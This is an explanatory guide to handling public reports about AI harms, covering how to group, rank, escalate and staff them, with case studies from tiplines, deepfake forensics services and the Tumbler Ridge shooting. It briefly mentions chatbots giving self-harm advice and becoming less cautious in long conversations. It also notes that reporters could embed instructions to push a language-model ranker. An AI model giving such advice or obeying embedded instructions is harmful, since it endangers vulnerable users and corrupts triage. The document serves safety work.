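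The software's best overall F1 score was 0.73, with a threshold of 0.9. F1 combines precision, the share of proposed matches that are real, with recall, the share of real matches that the software finds. Precision and recall of 73% each would give a score of 0.73. The average for English and Hindi was 0.85, so the software scored lower in the other languages.

Annotators agreed much more often on whether two messages made the same claim than on whether a message contained a claim at all. Confirming a cluster may therefore be one of the easier judgements to give to less experienced staff.

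*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent contest, in which 31 teams matched social-media posts to a database of up to 272,000 fact-checked claims. A system succeeded if a correct claim appeared among its first ten suggestions. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports a success rate of 92% when the post and the claim were in the same language and 85% when the languages could differ. These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores from 2021. The contest's measure suits a tool that gives a fact-checker ten options to choose from, but an automatic reply needs the first suggestion to be right, which is harder.

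About 15% of the links between posts and claims in the contest's original data depended on a picture or video, so no system could have found them from the text alone. Software can match copies of an image by giving each one a digital fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes the file or saves it in another format. This method can match copies of a deepfake shared around a school, but it won't link two different deepfakes from the same generator.

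### The Checkpoint tipline

In April 2019, nine days before voting began in India's general election, WhatsApp announced a tipline called Checkpoint, which the Indian start-up Proto ran on Meedan's software. People could forward a suspicious message, and a "verification center" would tell them whether it was true, false, misleading, disputed or out of scope, according to a press release WhatsApp sent to the journalism institute Poynter.

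Reporters tested the tipline immediately. BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp's New Tip Line Is Apparently "Not A Helpline" For Fake News* describes sending two links, three texts and three images about Indian politics and getting no verdict on any of them in more than 24 hours. Poynter found that a Wall Street Journal reporter waited over 30 hours. After BuzzFeed News asked about the silence, Proto published a page saying that the tipline was mainly for research and was "not a helpline". Proto expected far more submissions than it could verify. WhatsApp said it had never meant to suggest that everyone would get an answer.

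People kept sending messages anyway. By late May, WhatsApp had counted more than 75,000 claims in five languages (Firstpost, *WhatsApp's Tipline feature has received over 75,000 authentication requests*, 2019). *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count, 157,995 messages over four months, of which 82,676 were distinct. WhatsApp, Meedan and the researchers all published how many messages arrived but not how many verdicts were sent, so the share of people who got one is unknown. The evidence that few did comes from Proto's own warning and a handful of journalists' tests in the first days.

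Grouping duplicates could have let Proto cover far more messages with the same effort. The tipline received 88,662 text messages. Removing exact copies left 37,823, and matching those by embedding grouped them into 20,856 clusters. Removing exact copies, which simple software can do, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction.

The researchers had a journalist with fact-checking experience inspect the 559 clusters that contained at least five different messages. For each cluster, the journalist read the most typical message, the least typical and one chosen at random. In 98% of the clusters, all three made the same claim. Including the least typical message was sensible because this kind of clustering can form chains. If one message resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third can end up in the same cluster with nothing in common.

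In 257 of the clusters, the messages made checkable claims. These clusters contained 9,604 submissions, so one answer per cluster would have covered about 37 on average. Many of the other clusters were spam or messages about the tipline, including questions about what had happened to an earlier submission. Half of the submissions in a typical cluster arrived within about five hours, which left little time to write an answer before most people had asked.

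Answering each person separately was already known to be exhausting. During Brazil's 2018 election, the fact-checking project Comprova received more than 105,000 claims through a similar phone number. BuzzFeed News reported that Comprova's staff had to reply one by one to people who sent the same misleadingly captioned photo of a ballot box in a truck.

### What Checkpoint's overlap figures mean

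WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so researchers can't see which rumours are spreading in them. Kazemi and colleagues compared Checkpoint's tips with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. Of the images shared over 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, compared with 23% of texts. Only 12 of 119 popular clusters of texts matched anything in Indian fact-checkers' published work. Among the most-shared tenth of images, around 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups.

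This is good evidence that a tipline can pick up popular rumours, often early, but weaker evidence about WhatsApp as a whole, because people in open political groups may share different things from families in private chats. Only a quarter of the tipline's image clusters matched anything in the public groups. The rest may have come from private conversations, but nobody can measure what share of private rumours the tipline caught.

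The data didn't include Checkpoint's answers, so we also can't tell whether it slowed any rumour down. Among items that appeared both in tips and in the public groups, 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the first tip, so even an instant answer could have prevented at most those shares. The study covers only one election period, when interest in political rumours was unusually high.

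A chatbot company shouldn't expect similar coverage from public reports. If a rumour reaches 10,000 people, any of them can forward it to a tipline, whereas only the teenager saw the chatbot's advice until the parent looked. Unlike the researchers, the company could review a sample of its own conversation logs for harmful answers, where the law and its privacy terms allow, and work out what share of those answers people reported.

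### Why reports about AI are harder to group

The same flaw can produce different outputs. If a model becomes less cautious late in long conversations, one user might get advice on self-harm, another a dangerous diet plan in French, and a third instructions for mixing household chemicals. Embeddings of these three reports will be far apart, so matching by text won't group them.

One output can also have several causes. In the parent's case, the model may have become less cautious by turn 52, the product may have stored a note that the user was an adult novelist, and a filter that should have caught the answer may have missed it. Engineers might fix one cause and close the case while the other two still affect people. Another report may read just like the parent's but come from a companion app with a different model and fault.

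A team needs to group reports twice, once by what happened to the person, which helps the team reply and offer support, and once by suspected cause, which helps engineers. A report can belong to several cause groups, and reviewers should be able to move it as they learn more.

Text similarity works reasonably well for grouping reports by harm. Grouping them by cause depends more on details the product can attach automatically, such as the model version, access route, conversation length and date. If 30 reports that look unrelated all come from conversations longer than 50 turns, and most began after the same update, an engineer can start by checking how that update affected long conversations. The product has to record the same details for ordinary conversations too, because this pattern in length would be unsurprising if most conversations are long.

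Sending one answer to the whole group is also riskier than sending one fact-check to everyone who forwarded the same rumour, because the answer may not be true for everyone. A parent whose report was put in the wrong cluster would be wrongly told that the problem is fixed, and may stop watching the child's conversations. The team can safely automate an acknowledgement and a crisis line number, but a person should confirm the match before anyone receives an explanation or hears that the problem is solved.

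### A ranking rule

After the danger check has separated the emergencies, the team decides what to read next by scoring each cluster on five factors, using the rule below.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No harm | Annoyance or small loss | Serious loss of money, health or rights | Death, grave injury or sexual abuse |
| People exposed | One | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | More |
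| Irreversibility | Easy to undo | Takes effort to undo | Only partly reversible | Permanent |
| Time pressure | A month's delay changes nothing | A week matters | A day matters | Hours matter |
| Reproducibility | Untested, or not reproduced | Reproduced | – | – |

Priority = severity × (1 + people exposed + irreversibility + time pressure) + reproducibility

Multiplying by severity keeps trivial problems from reaching the top of the ranking just because they are widespread. A minor harm scores at most 11, while a permanent, grave harm to one person scores at least 12. The scale for the number of people exposed rises in large steps because nobody can estimate that number precisely.

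Reproducibility adds only one point. A few tries will usually miss a rare fault, so failing to reproduce the output shouldn't move a report down the queue. Reproducing it mainly helps engineers start work sooner.

Here is the rule applied to four invented cases:

| Case | Reports received | Severity | Exposed | Irreversibility | Time | Reproduced | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a 15-year-old advice on self-harm | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
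| Sexual deepfake of a pupil circulates in a school | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Chatbot gives the wrong deadline for voter registration, four days before the real one | 40 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Chatbot sounds condescending after an update | 900 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Some of these scores are guesses. The parent knows of one affected child, but other teenagers use the same product, so the first case gets a 2 for people exposed. If the flaw affected only that child, the case would drop to 21 and the deepfake case would rank above it. Both need human review the same day, and the danger check should already have flagged them. When a factor is unknown, the team should enter the worst plausible score until someone has investigated.

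A cluster should take the score of its most serious report, because an average would hide one injury among 50 mild complaints. Software should recalculate the score whenever a report joins the cluster.

The weights are a matter of judgement, but a team can test them. Two people separately score 50 closed cases, and the team compares the resulting rankings with the order in which it now wishes it had handled those cases. If the two people often disagree about severity, defining it more clearly will help more than changing the weights.

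### Why the number of reports misleads

Ranking the four cases by number of reports would exactly reverse the order, putting the condescending chatbot first and the self-harm advice last. People easily notice an irritating tone and can complain about it with one click, but someone who gets dangerous advice may not report it because they believe it, feel ashamed or are too ill.

Counts are more useful on a tipline. Kazemi and colleagues explain that fact-checkers want to know how widely a claim is spreading, partly because checking an obscure rumour can bring it more attention. Each forwarded copy is some evidence of that spread, but the number of copies doesn't measure how harmful a claim is. Checkpoint's largest political cluster, with 2,121 submissions, contained misleading advice for voters who found their names missing from the register. Its largest non-political rumour, with 1,000 submissions,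 was that three blue ticks on WhatsApp meant the government had seen a message. Misleading forty people about how to vote would probably do more harm than worrying a thousand about ticks.

One person or event can also produce many reports. OpenAI notes in its child-safety reporting figures for the first half of 2025 that it may file several reports about the same user or content. An organised campaign can deliberately submit many complaints about the same thing, and AI makes it easy to word each one differently. Counting separate accounts and checking how old they are both help a little.

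The team should still watch the counts, because a sudden rise after an update is often the first sign that something has broken. The rule uses them only as one clue to how many people were exposed, so 500 more complaints about tone can't displace the parent.

### Finding a few emergencies among thousands of reports

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 50 of them are urgent. A classifier, meaning software that sorts items into categories, correctly flags 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 540 reports, of which only 45 are urgent.

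| | Marked urgent | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really urgent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not urgent | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 marked reports are urgent, a precision of about 8%. Ordinary reports outnumber urgent ones 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on ordinary reports produces eleven false alarms for every urgent report the classifier catches. The classifier also misses five urgent reports, which stay in the pile that nobody plans to read soon.

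Making the classifier more sensitive produces many more false alarms. If a lower threshold caught 49 of the 50 emergencies but wrongly marked 15% of the other reports, the team would find four more emergencies but have to read about 1,000 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile when lives are at stake, but it depends on how many reports the team can read in a day.

A second stage of review usually works better. A reviewer looks at the conversation log for each of the 543 marked reports and, if necessary, asks the reporter a question. If reviewers keep 95% of the real emergencies and reject 90% of the false alarms, they send about 43 real cases and 50 false ones to the specialists. Precision rises from 8% to 46%, but reviewers miss two more emergencies. The second stage should use information that the classifier didn't have, because another model that reads the same two sentences from the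 parent will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The question on the form about immediate danger helps even more. If 400 people answer yes and 40 of them are right, the same classifier, used only on those 400 reports, would mark 36 real emergencies and 18 false alarms, so two-thirds of its marks would be correct. But it would miss four emergencies, so a team that can read 400 reports should read them all.

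Random checks of the low-priority pile are necessary, but they are a poor way to find the particular people who need urgent help. If the team reads 500 of the 9,457 unmarked reports, it has about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the five missed emergencies. To have a 95% chance, it would need to read about 4,300.

These checks are much better at revealing that the classifier has stopped working. Suppose a new kind of harm appears and the classifier catches only five of the 50 urgent reports. The same check of 500 would then have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 45 the classifier missed. Finding none is only partly reassuring, since at the usual 95% confidence level there could be as many as 55 urgent reports left in the pile. Combining the results of weekly checks gives a much clearer answer than any single check.

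### Automated triage in 2025 and 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a free tool that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including abuse generated by AI (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Unlike fingerprints, which can find copies of images that investigators already know, the tool looks for images that nobody has identified before. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate, based on images uploaded by users, that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. If people review every flag, they would have 48% fewer images to review.

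OpenAI also found that an image flagged by the new tool was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the old tool. This is the same improvement, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. The comparison doesn't include the share of the old tool's flags that were correct. If that share was 8%, as in the example above, the new share would be about 15%, and most flags would still be false alarms.

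Two early users of the tool measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable. At fal, which counted only high-confidence flags, reviewers confirmed 72% of them as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. A team that adopts such a tool has to measure precision on its own reports.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the tool's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They praise OpenAI for publishing these figures, since makers of similar tools don't, and think those tools probably have biases too. Random checks should therefore sample each group and language separately, because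 a single sample of all reports may include too few from the groups the software serves worst.

Human review doesn't automatically correct these misses. In an account of its measures against child exploitation, OpenAI says that its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it. An image that the classifier misses will therefore reach a person only if somebody reports it or a random check includes it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want the new tool must show that they can review the material it flags and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

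An image tool also has an easier job than a language model that ranks public reports. The image contains most of the evidence, whereas a report may be two sentences from a frightened parent, a joke, or a made-up story. The 2025 matching contest showed that software can find related claims well, but it didn't test whether a model can recognise an emergency. Anyone can also try to manipulate the ranking by including instructions for the model to put their report first.

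A cautious team could first have a language model score several months of old reports, then compare the scores with what reviewers later learned. If the results are good, the team can let the model move new reports up the queue but not down. False alarms would then take up some of reviewers' time. An urgent report that the model missed would keep the priority that the form and the ranking rule gave it, but it would wait longer whenever the model moved another report ahead of it.

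## Passing cases to experts, police and child-protection bodies

Ranking puts the parent's report at the top of the queue, but the reviewer who opens it may have only a few weeks' training and no experience with suicidal children. An escalation ladder sets out in advance whom the reviewer should call, how long to wait for an answer, and how much of the child's conversation to pass on. The deadlines in the ladder below are rough judgements about what a team could manage and don't come from a study.

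| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Who may decide | What information may travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line reviewer | Any report, starting with those that mention present danger | 15 minutes if someone may be in danger | May send crisis numbers, save the log and pass the case on; may not close a danger case alone | The report and the conversation it concerns, inside the team only |
| Subject specialist, such as an expert in child protection or violent threats | Possible serious harm, or the reviewer can't tell | One hour if someone may be in danger, otherwise one working day | May close the case or recommend outside contact; may call emergency services if the decision-maker doesn't answer | The relevant messages with enough context to judge them; names only if needed |
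| Decision-maker on call | A specialist recommends outside contact or wants a feature switched off | 30 minutes, at any hour | May contact police, a parent or another company; may restrict a feature | The specialist's summary, the key passages, the user's identity and location |
| Outside body, such as police or a child-protection centre | Credible risk to life, a legal duty to report, or a question nobody on the team can answer | At once for a risk to life, with a call to confirm receipt | Makes its own decision | What it needs to find and protect people, including the AI's replies; illegal images only by the route the law provides |

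If everyone took all the time they are allowed, an emergency would take an hour and 45 minutes to reach the police. A reviewer who sees a live threat should therefore call the specialist and the decision-maker at the same time.

In the parent's case, the reviewer sends a crisis line number and asks whether the girl is safe. Suppose the parent answers that the girl has locked herself in the bathroom. The parent is outside the door and the company may be on another continent, so the reviewer should tell the parent to call the local emergency number. The reviewer should then fetch the specialist. If a stranger who knew only a username had sent the report, the company might be the only one able to locate the girl.

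People who are mainly a danger to themselves need a separate rule. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to police because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It has since added alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. The parents can't read the conversations, and if reviewers see signs of acute distress, the alert contains only what the parent needs to keep the child safe, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Contacting a parent or crisis counsellor will often do less harm than sending police. But if the danger is immediate and no adult answers, emergency services may be the only option.

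### Sending suspicious clips to forensic experts

Some questions need expertise that few teams have. If someone forwards a recording in which a politician seems to confess to a crime, the team may need a forensic analyst to judge whether software generated the voice. Two services offer this kind of help.

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit belongs to the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group that runs the service in partnership with Meta. Its WhatsApp tipline opened to the public on 25 March 2024, weeks before a general election. A case goes through three steps:

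1. Someone forwards an audio note or a video to the Unit's WhatsApp number, where a chatbot receives it in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu.
2. The Unit's staff examine it, working with 11 fact-checking partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *Curbing misinformation in India* (2024).
3. The sender receives an assessment of whether the clip is AI-generated or contains AI-made elements, according to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

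Fact-checkers and newsrooms can use the same number. The Unit's head, Pamposh Raina, told MediaNews4U at the launch that the Unit would deal with clips that could mislead people on matters of public importance, and that it was still recruiting partners and experts. The tipline has received "hundreds of messages", according to TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation*. That is far fewer than Checkpoint received in 2019. The Unit's narrower scope probably explains part of the difference, and gives a small group of specialists some chance of reviewing every message.

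The human-rights organisation WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. The Force receives clips from journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights defenders who can't resolve them, rather than directly from the public. WITNESS passes the clips to outside forensic specialists, who use their own judgement to assess them. The assessment then goes back to the local journalists and fact-checkers. The Force takes only some of the hardest cases, and its growth depends on its partners' capacity, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*. It also examines recordings that somebody has dismissed as fake, since a politician can call a genuine clip a deepfake.

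GIJN reported that during the pilot, about 40 research and commercial experts analysed dozens of clips and investigated six high-impact cases in depth. The project's manager, Shirin Anlen, said fake audio seemed both the easiest kind of fake to make and the hardest to detect.

Experts often can't give a firm answer. WITNESS found that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, for reasons such as heavy file compression or a lack of similar material in the tool's training data. The Force picks difficult cases, so the tools would probably do better on an ordinary sample. Still, WITNESS (2025) describes a clip that suited the tools, with one person speaking to the camera, clear audio and no background noise, and notes that most manipulated media is much messier. Tech Policy Press reports that long, highly realistic videos were outpacing detection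 in the Force's 2025 cases.

Published turnaround times are hard to find for either service, and WITNESS promises only a "timely" assessment. Many tips about a rumour can arrive within hours, as they did on Checkpoint, so a careful two-day analysis may come after most people have made up their minds. A team that relies on outside experts should send an interim reply the same day. It should also decide beforehand what to say if the experts remain unsure, and that reply has to make clear that an inconclusive result doesn't mean the clip is genuine.

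Neither service would be much use to the pupil in the school deepfake case. The pupil already knows the picture is false, the harm is the same whichever tool made it, and sending the image to a network of analysts could break the law. That case should go to the police or a child-protection body.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then apparently died by suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, a teacher's aide, and five pupils aged 12 and 13, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The company had found the account through its own monitoring rather than a public report, but a team handling public reports faces the same later decisions.

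In June 2025 the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI's threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company concluded that the account did not meet it.

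The threshold depended heavily on whether a threat was "imminent". The staff who saw no imminent threat in June may have been right, since the attack came eight months later. A rule that requires imminence misses people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act.

It is much less clear that a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew the shooter. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to keep the guns for longer, or they might have added it to their records without acting on it.

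O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The referral criteria also cover users who pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to police under these criteria if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

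According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". The company may therefore have adopted a looser rule before the attack without reopening the June case. Any team that lowers its threshold should review the cases it turned down under the old one. Osman (2026) reported that Solomon asked OpenAI to do this for every message it had flagged in the past year, and that he said the chief executive, Sam Altman, told him the work was already under way.

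The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning users had missed. A ban can therefore make a team lose track of a dangerous person who still uses the product.

In April 2026 Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). Families sued, and in September the province did too. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts the province's suit as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in the same Californian court. The suit alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that leaders overruled them.

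The suit relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 Californian ruling about a psychotherapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. No court has yet extended that duty to an AI company. The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If courts accept that argument, a team that advertises a referral procedure could be liable for running it badly.

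Outsiders have been unable to judge the June decision for themselves because they couldn't read the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province, Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). On 5 December 2026, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that a California judge had ordered their release.

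### OpenAI's procedure and its 200 referrals

OpenAI published its current procedure in April 2026. It has four stages:

1. Automated tools scan conversations and accounts for signs of harmful activity.
2. Trained reviewers read what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach that leads to a ban, or pass it on.
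3. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk using structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

OpenAI's stages resemble the ladder above, but the company gives no deadlines, doesn't say who makes the final decision, and doesn't list what it sends to the police. The procedure also starts with automated detection, and OpenAI doesn't explain how a warning from a parent or classmate would enter it, although someone who knows the user may be much better than a reviewer at telling a threat from a short story.

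On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria raised the number. Even a known rise could come from a lower threshold, better detection, more users or more people planning violence.

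OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as examples. One is about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral probably isn't among the 200.

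The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, the police couldn't see whether the user or the chatbot had steered the conversation towards violence. A team that passes on a threat should include both sides of the exchange, because leaving out the replies also hides its own product's part in what happened.

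OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be how many cases reached the deeper investigation, how many went to the police, and how often the police found a real danger.

### How sure a team should be before it calls the police

After Tumbler Ridge, the argument for a lower threshold for police referrals seems obvious. Experienced staff were alarmed, but a strict rule kept their concerns inside the company. Someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date and address. A mistaken referral usually leads to an unpleasant visit, while a missed attack can kill children. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) used the case to argue for covering chatbots in Canada's planned online-harms law, and British Columbia's premier called for national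 rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

Reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which alarming account would belong to a killer. Suppose that 5,000 users a year write about violence in ways that worry a reviewer, and five of them will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 users, including two of the five. A looser rule refers 1,000, including four. The looser rule finds two more attackers but also sends police to 948 more people who would not have attacked anyone. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be much better or worse. The choice of rule also depends on how often a police visit prevents an attack and what happens to people who are visited needlessly.

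Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the threshold. He fears that a duty to report would lead companies to monitor users more closely, expose innocent people to police investigations, and spread from chatbots to email, text messages and stored files. He would judge companies by whether they follow a sound process, and would require them to publish their standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. OpenAI gave a related reason for caution, telling The Wall Street Journal that unnecessary police contact can distress individuals and families.

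Publishing the standard would make the system easier to judge, but it would not have changed the decision in June 2025, when, by OpenAI's account, the company followed its own rule. The user had already lost much of their privacy by then, because software had scanned the conversations and staff had read them, so keeping the police out protected the user only from an investigation.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may keep quiet, and then nobody will suggest that they get help. This is plausible, though there is little direct evidence for it. At two referrals a day among hundreds of millions of users, the risk to any one user is tiny, and people still see therapists in places where a therapist may have to warn others about a threat. But users will react to what they have heard, and more of them will hear about a man who spent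 54 days in custody than about the referral rate.

A parent or friend who reports a threat has volunteered the information, so acting on it requires no general monitoring. But a malicious person could fake a screenshot to send armed police to an enemy's house. An AI company can check the screenshot against its own log within minutes. An independent body has no log, so it should urge the reporter to call the police directly and offer help with explaining what they saw.

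Besides banning a user or calling the police, a company can alert a parent. In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Companies should probably set a low threshold for showing a case to a specialist, who can then suggest a call to a parent or a crisis service, and a higher threshold for contacting the police. The police threshold shouldn't require a stated target or date, and a case that falls just short of it should get a second look after a few weeks.

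### When the receiver gets more reports than it can use

The United States has more than 25 years' experience of sending the authorities large numbers of reports about child sexual abuse. Online companies there must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. Specialised police task forces then close each report, investigate it, or send it to a local force.

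In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied the CyberTipline from the viewpoints of the companies, NCMEC and the police. They found that it is "enormously valuable", in Ortutay and O'Brien's summary (*Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*), but falls well short of its potential. Police receive more reports than they can handle, and many reports lack the details investigators need. NCMEC has struggled to quickly introduce technology that would help police sort the reports, and legal limits on both NCMEC and the police slow the work further.

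The most damaging result is that officers can't tell which reports to put first. They told the researchers that they spend time on reports that turn out not to matter and overlook some that look minor but would have led them to a child in danger, according to Lawfare. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, according to Techdirt. Several reports can concern the same person, so the rest are not necessarily worthless.

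NCMEC labels reports "informational" when they are of little use for opening an investigation. Such reports made up about 37% of the total in 2021, about half in 2022 and 2023, and 22% in 2024, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. The 2024 share was 4.6 million reports, which implies a total of about 21 million, down from about 36 million the year before. On these rounded figures, the number of other reports also fell, from about 18 million to about 16 million, so better reporting explains only part of the improvement, and police gained mostly by receiving fewer informational reports.

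*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of the published data, found that reports had risen in a straight line over a decade, largely because social media had more user accounts. This growth was steadier than talk of an explosion suggests, but it still nearly overwhelmed NCMEC.

AI companies so far file a small but growing share of CyberTipline reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it filed in the first half of 2025. At that pace, its yearly total would equal a little over 1% of the reports NCMEC received in 2024. A total for all AI companies is harder to find.

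OpenAI sends NCMEC about 700 reports a day, more than 300 times its rate of police referrals over violence. The two legal duties differ, and an illegal image is much easier to recognise than an intention to kill. Still, a government that required companies to report every violent conversation could easily give police forces the same problem the CyberTipline has.

Where the law leaves the company a choice, fewer but fuller reports would serve investigators better. A useful report identifies the user and their likely location, includes the relevant material, and explains why a reviewer thinks the case is urgent. For sexual images, it should also state whether the reviewer believes AI made the picture, because police may otherwise search for a child who doesn't exist. OpenAI files supplementary reports on the worst cases, such as continuing abuse of a child. A team can also ask the police every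 few months which of its last 20 referrals helped, and revise its report template accordingly.

### Where escalation breaks down

When a dozen people discuss a case, each can reasonably assume that somebody else will act on it. Every escalated case therefore needs one named owner, who keeps it until the next person explicitly accepts it. Emailing a shared inbox doesn't count as handing over a case. The owner should also stay responsible after a referral, because police may lose the message or come back with questions.

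The parent may well find the conversation at eleven on a Saturday night. If the office is closed until Monday, nobody can meet a 15-minute deadline, and an automatic reply that promises an answer in two working days could leave the parent waiting for help that won't come that night. An organisation too small to cover nights should say so above the send button and give the local emergency number there. An organisation with a night rota should test it by sending a made-up emergency report at three in the morning.

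Police also need to reach the company at night. According to OpenAI, governments made 28 emergency requests for its users' data in the first half of 2026. They made 10 in the previous six months, and the company disclosed data in only one of those cases. Someone on call has to be able to check that a caller is a police officer, find the account, and judge whether the emergency justifies releasing a private conversation.

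The hardest failure to see from outside is when a company consults experts who have no power to act. OpenAI's mental-health and behavioural experts "help" with difficult cases, but that wording doesn't specify what happens when they disagree with the person who decides. If the province's allegation about Tumbler Ridge is true, the reviewers made the right recommendation and it went no further. A team can guard against this by making the specialist's recommendation take effect unless the decision-maker overrules it in writing, with reasons, within the 30 minutes. A warning then still goes out if the decision-maker is asleep or undecided. The specialist will sometimes call the police about a harmless person, and the team should review those cases every month.

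## How many reports a team can handle

The escalation ladder gives a reviewer 15 minutes to act when someone may be in danger. Reviewers can't meet that limit if they all already have more cases than they can finish. The wait depends mostly on how many cases arrive, how long each one takes and how many hours reviewers have for them. A manager can estimate all three from a few weeks of records.

### Capacity, utilisation and Little's law

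Arrivals are the cases that reach reviewers each day, after software has grouped the reports and closed the ones it can. Handling time is the average number of minutes a reviewer spends on a case, including writing notes and a reply. Productive hours are the part of a shift that reviewers spend on cases rather than on breaks, training, meetings and recovery from disturbing material.

A team's capacity is the number of reviewers times their productive minutes, divided by the handling time. Utilisation is arrivals divided by capacity.

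Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, connects the backlog to the wait:

Average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, if 1,440 cases arrive each day and 720 are waiting on average, the average wait is half a day. The law holds whatever order the team reads cases in, provided that the backlog isn't growing indefinitely and the averages cover a long enough period. Teams can also use it to check their own figures. If a manager reports an average wait of two hours, with 3,000 cases waiting and 1,440 arriving a day, there is a mistake somewhere, because the average wait should be about two days.

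Individual waits can differ widely from the average. With the same 720 cases waiting, a team that reads the most urgent first might get to the parent's report in minutes and leave complaints about tone for a week.

### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 12,000 reports a day. All the figures below are invented, but they are plausible for a large product.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
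| Clusters after grouping | 12,000 ÷ 2.5 reports per cluster | 4,800 |
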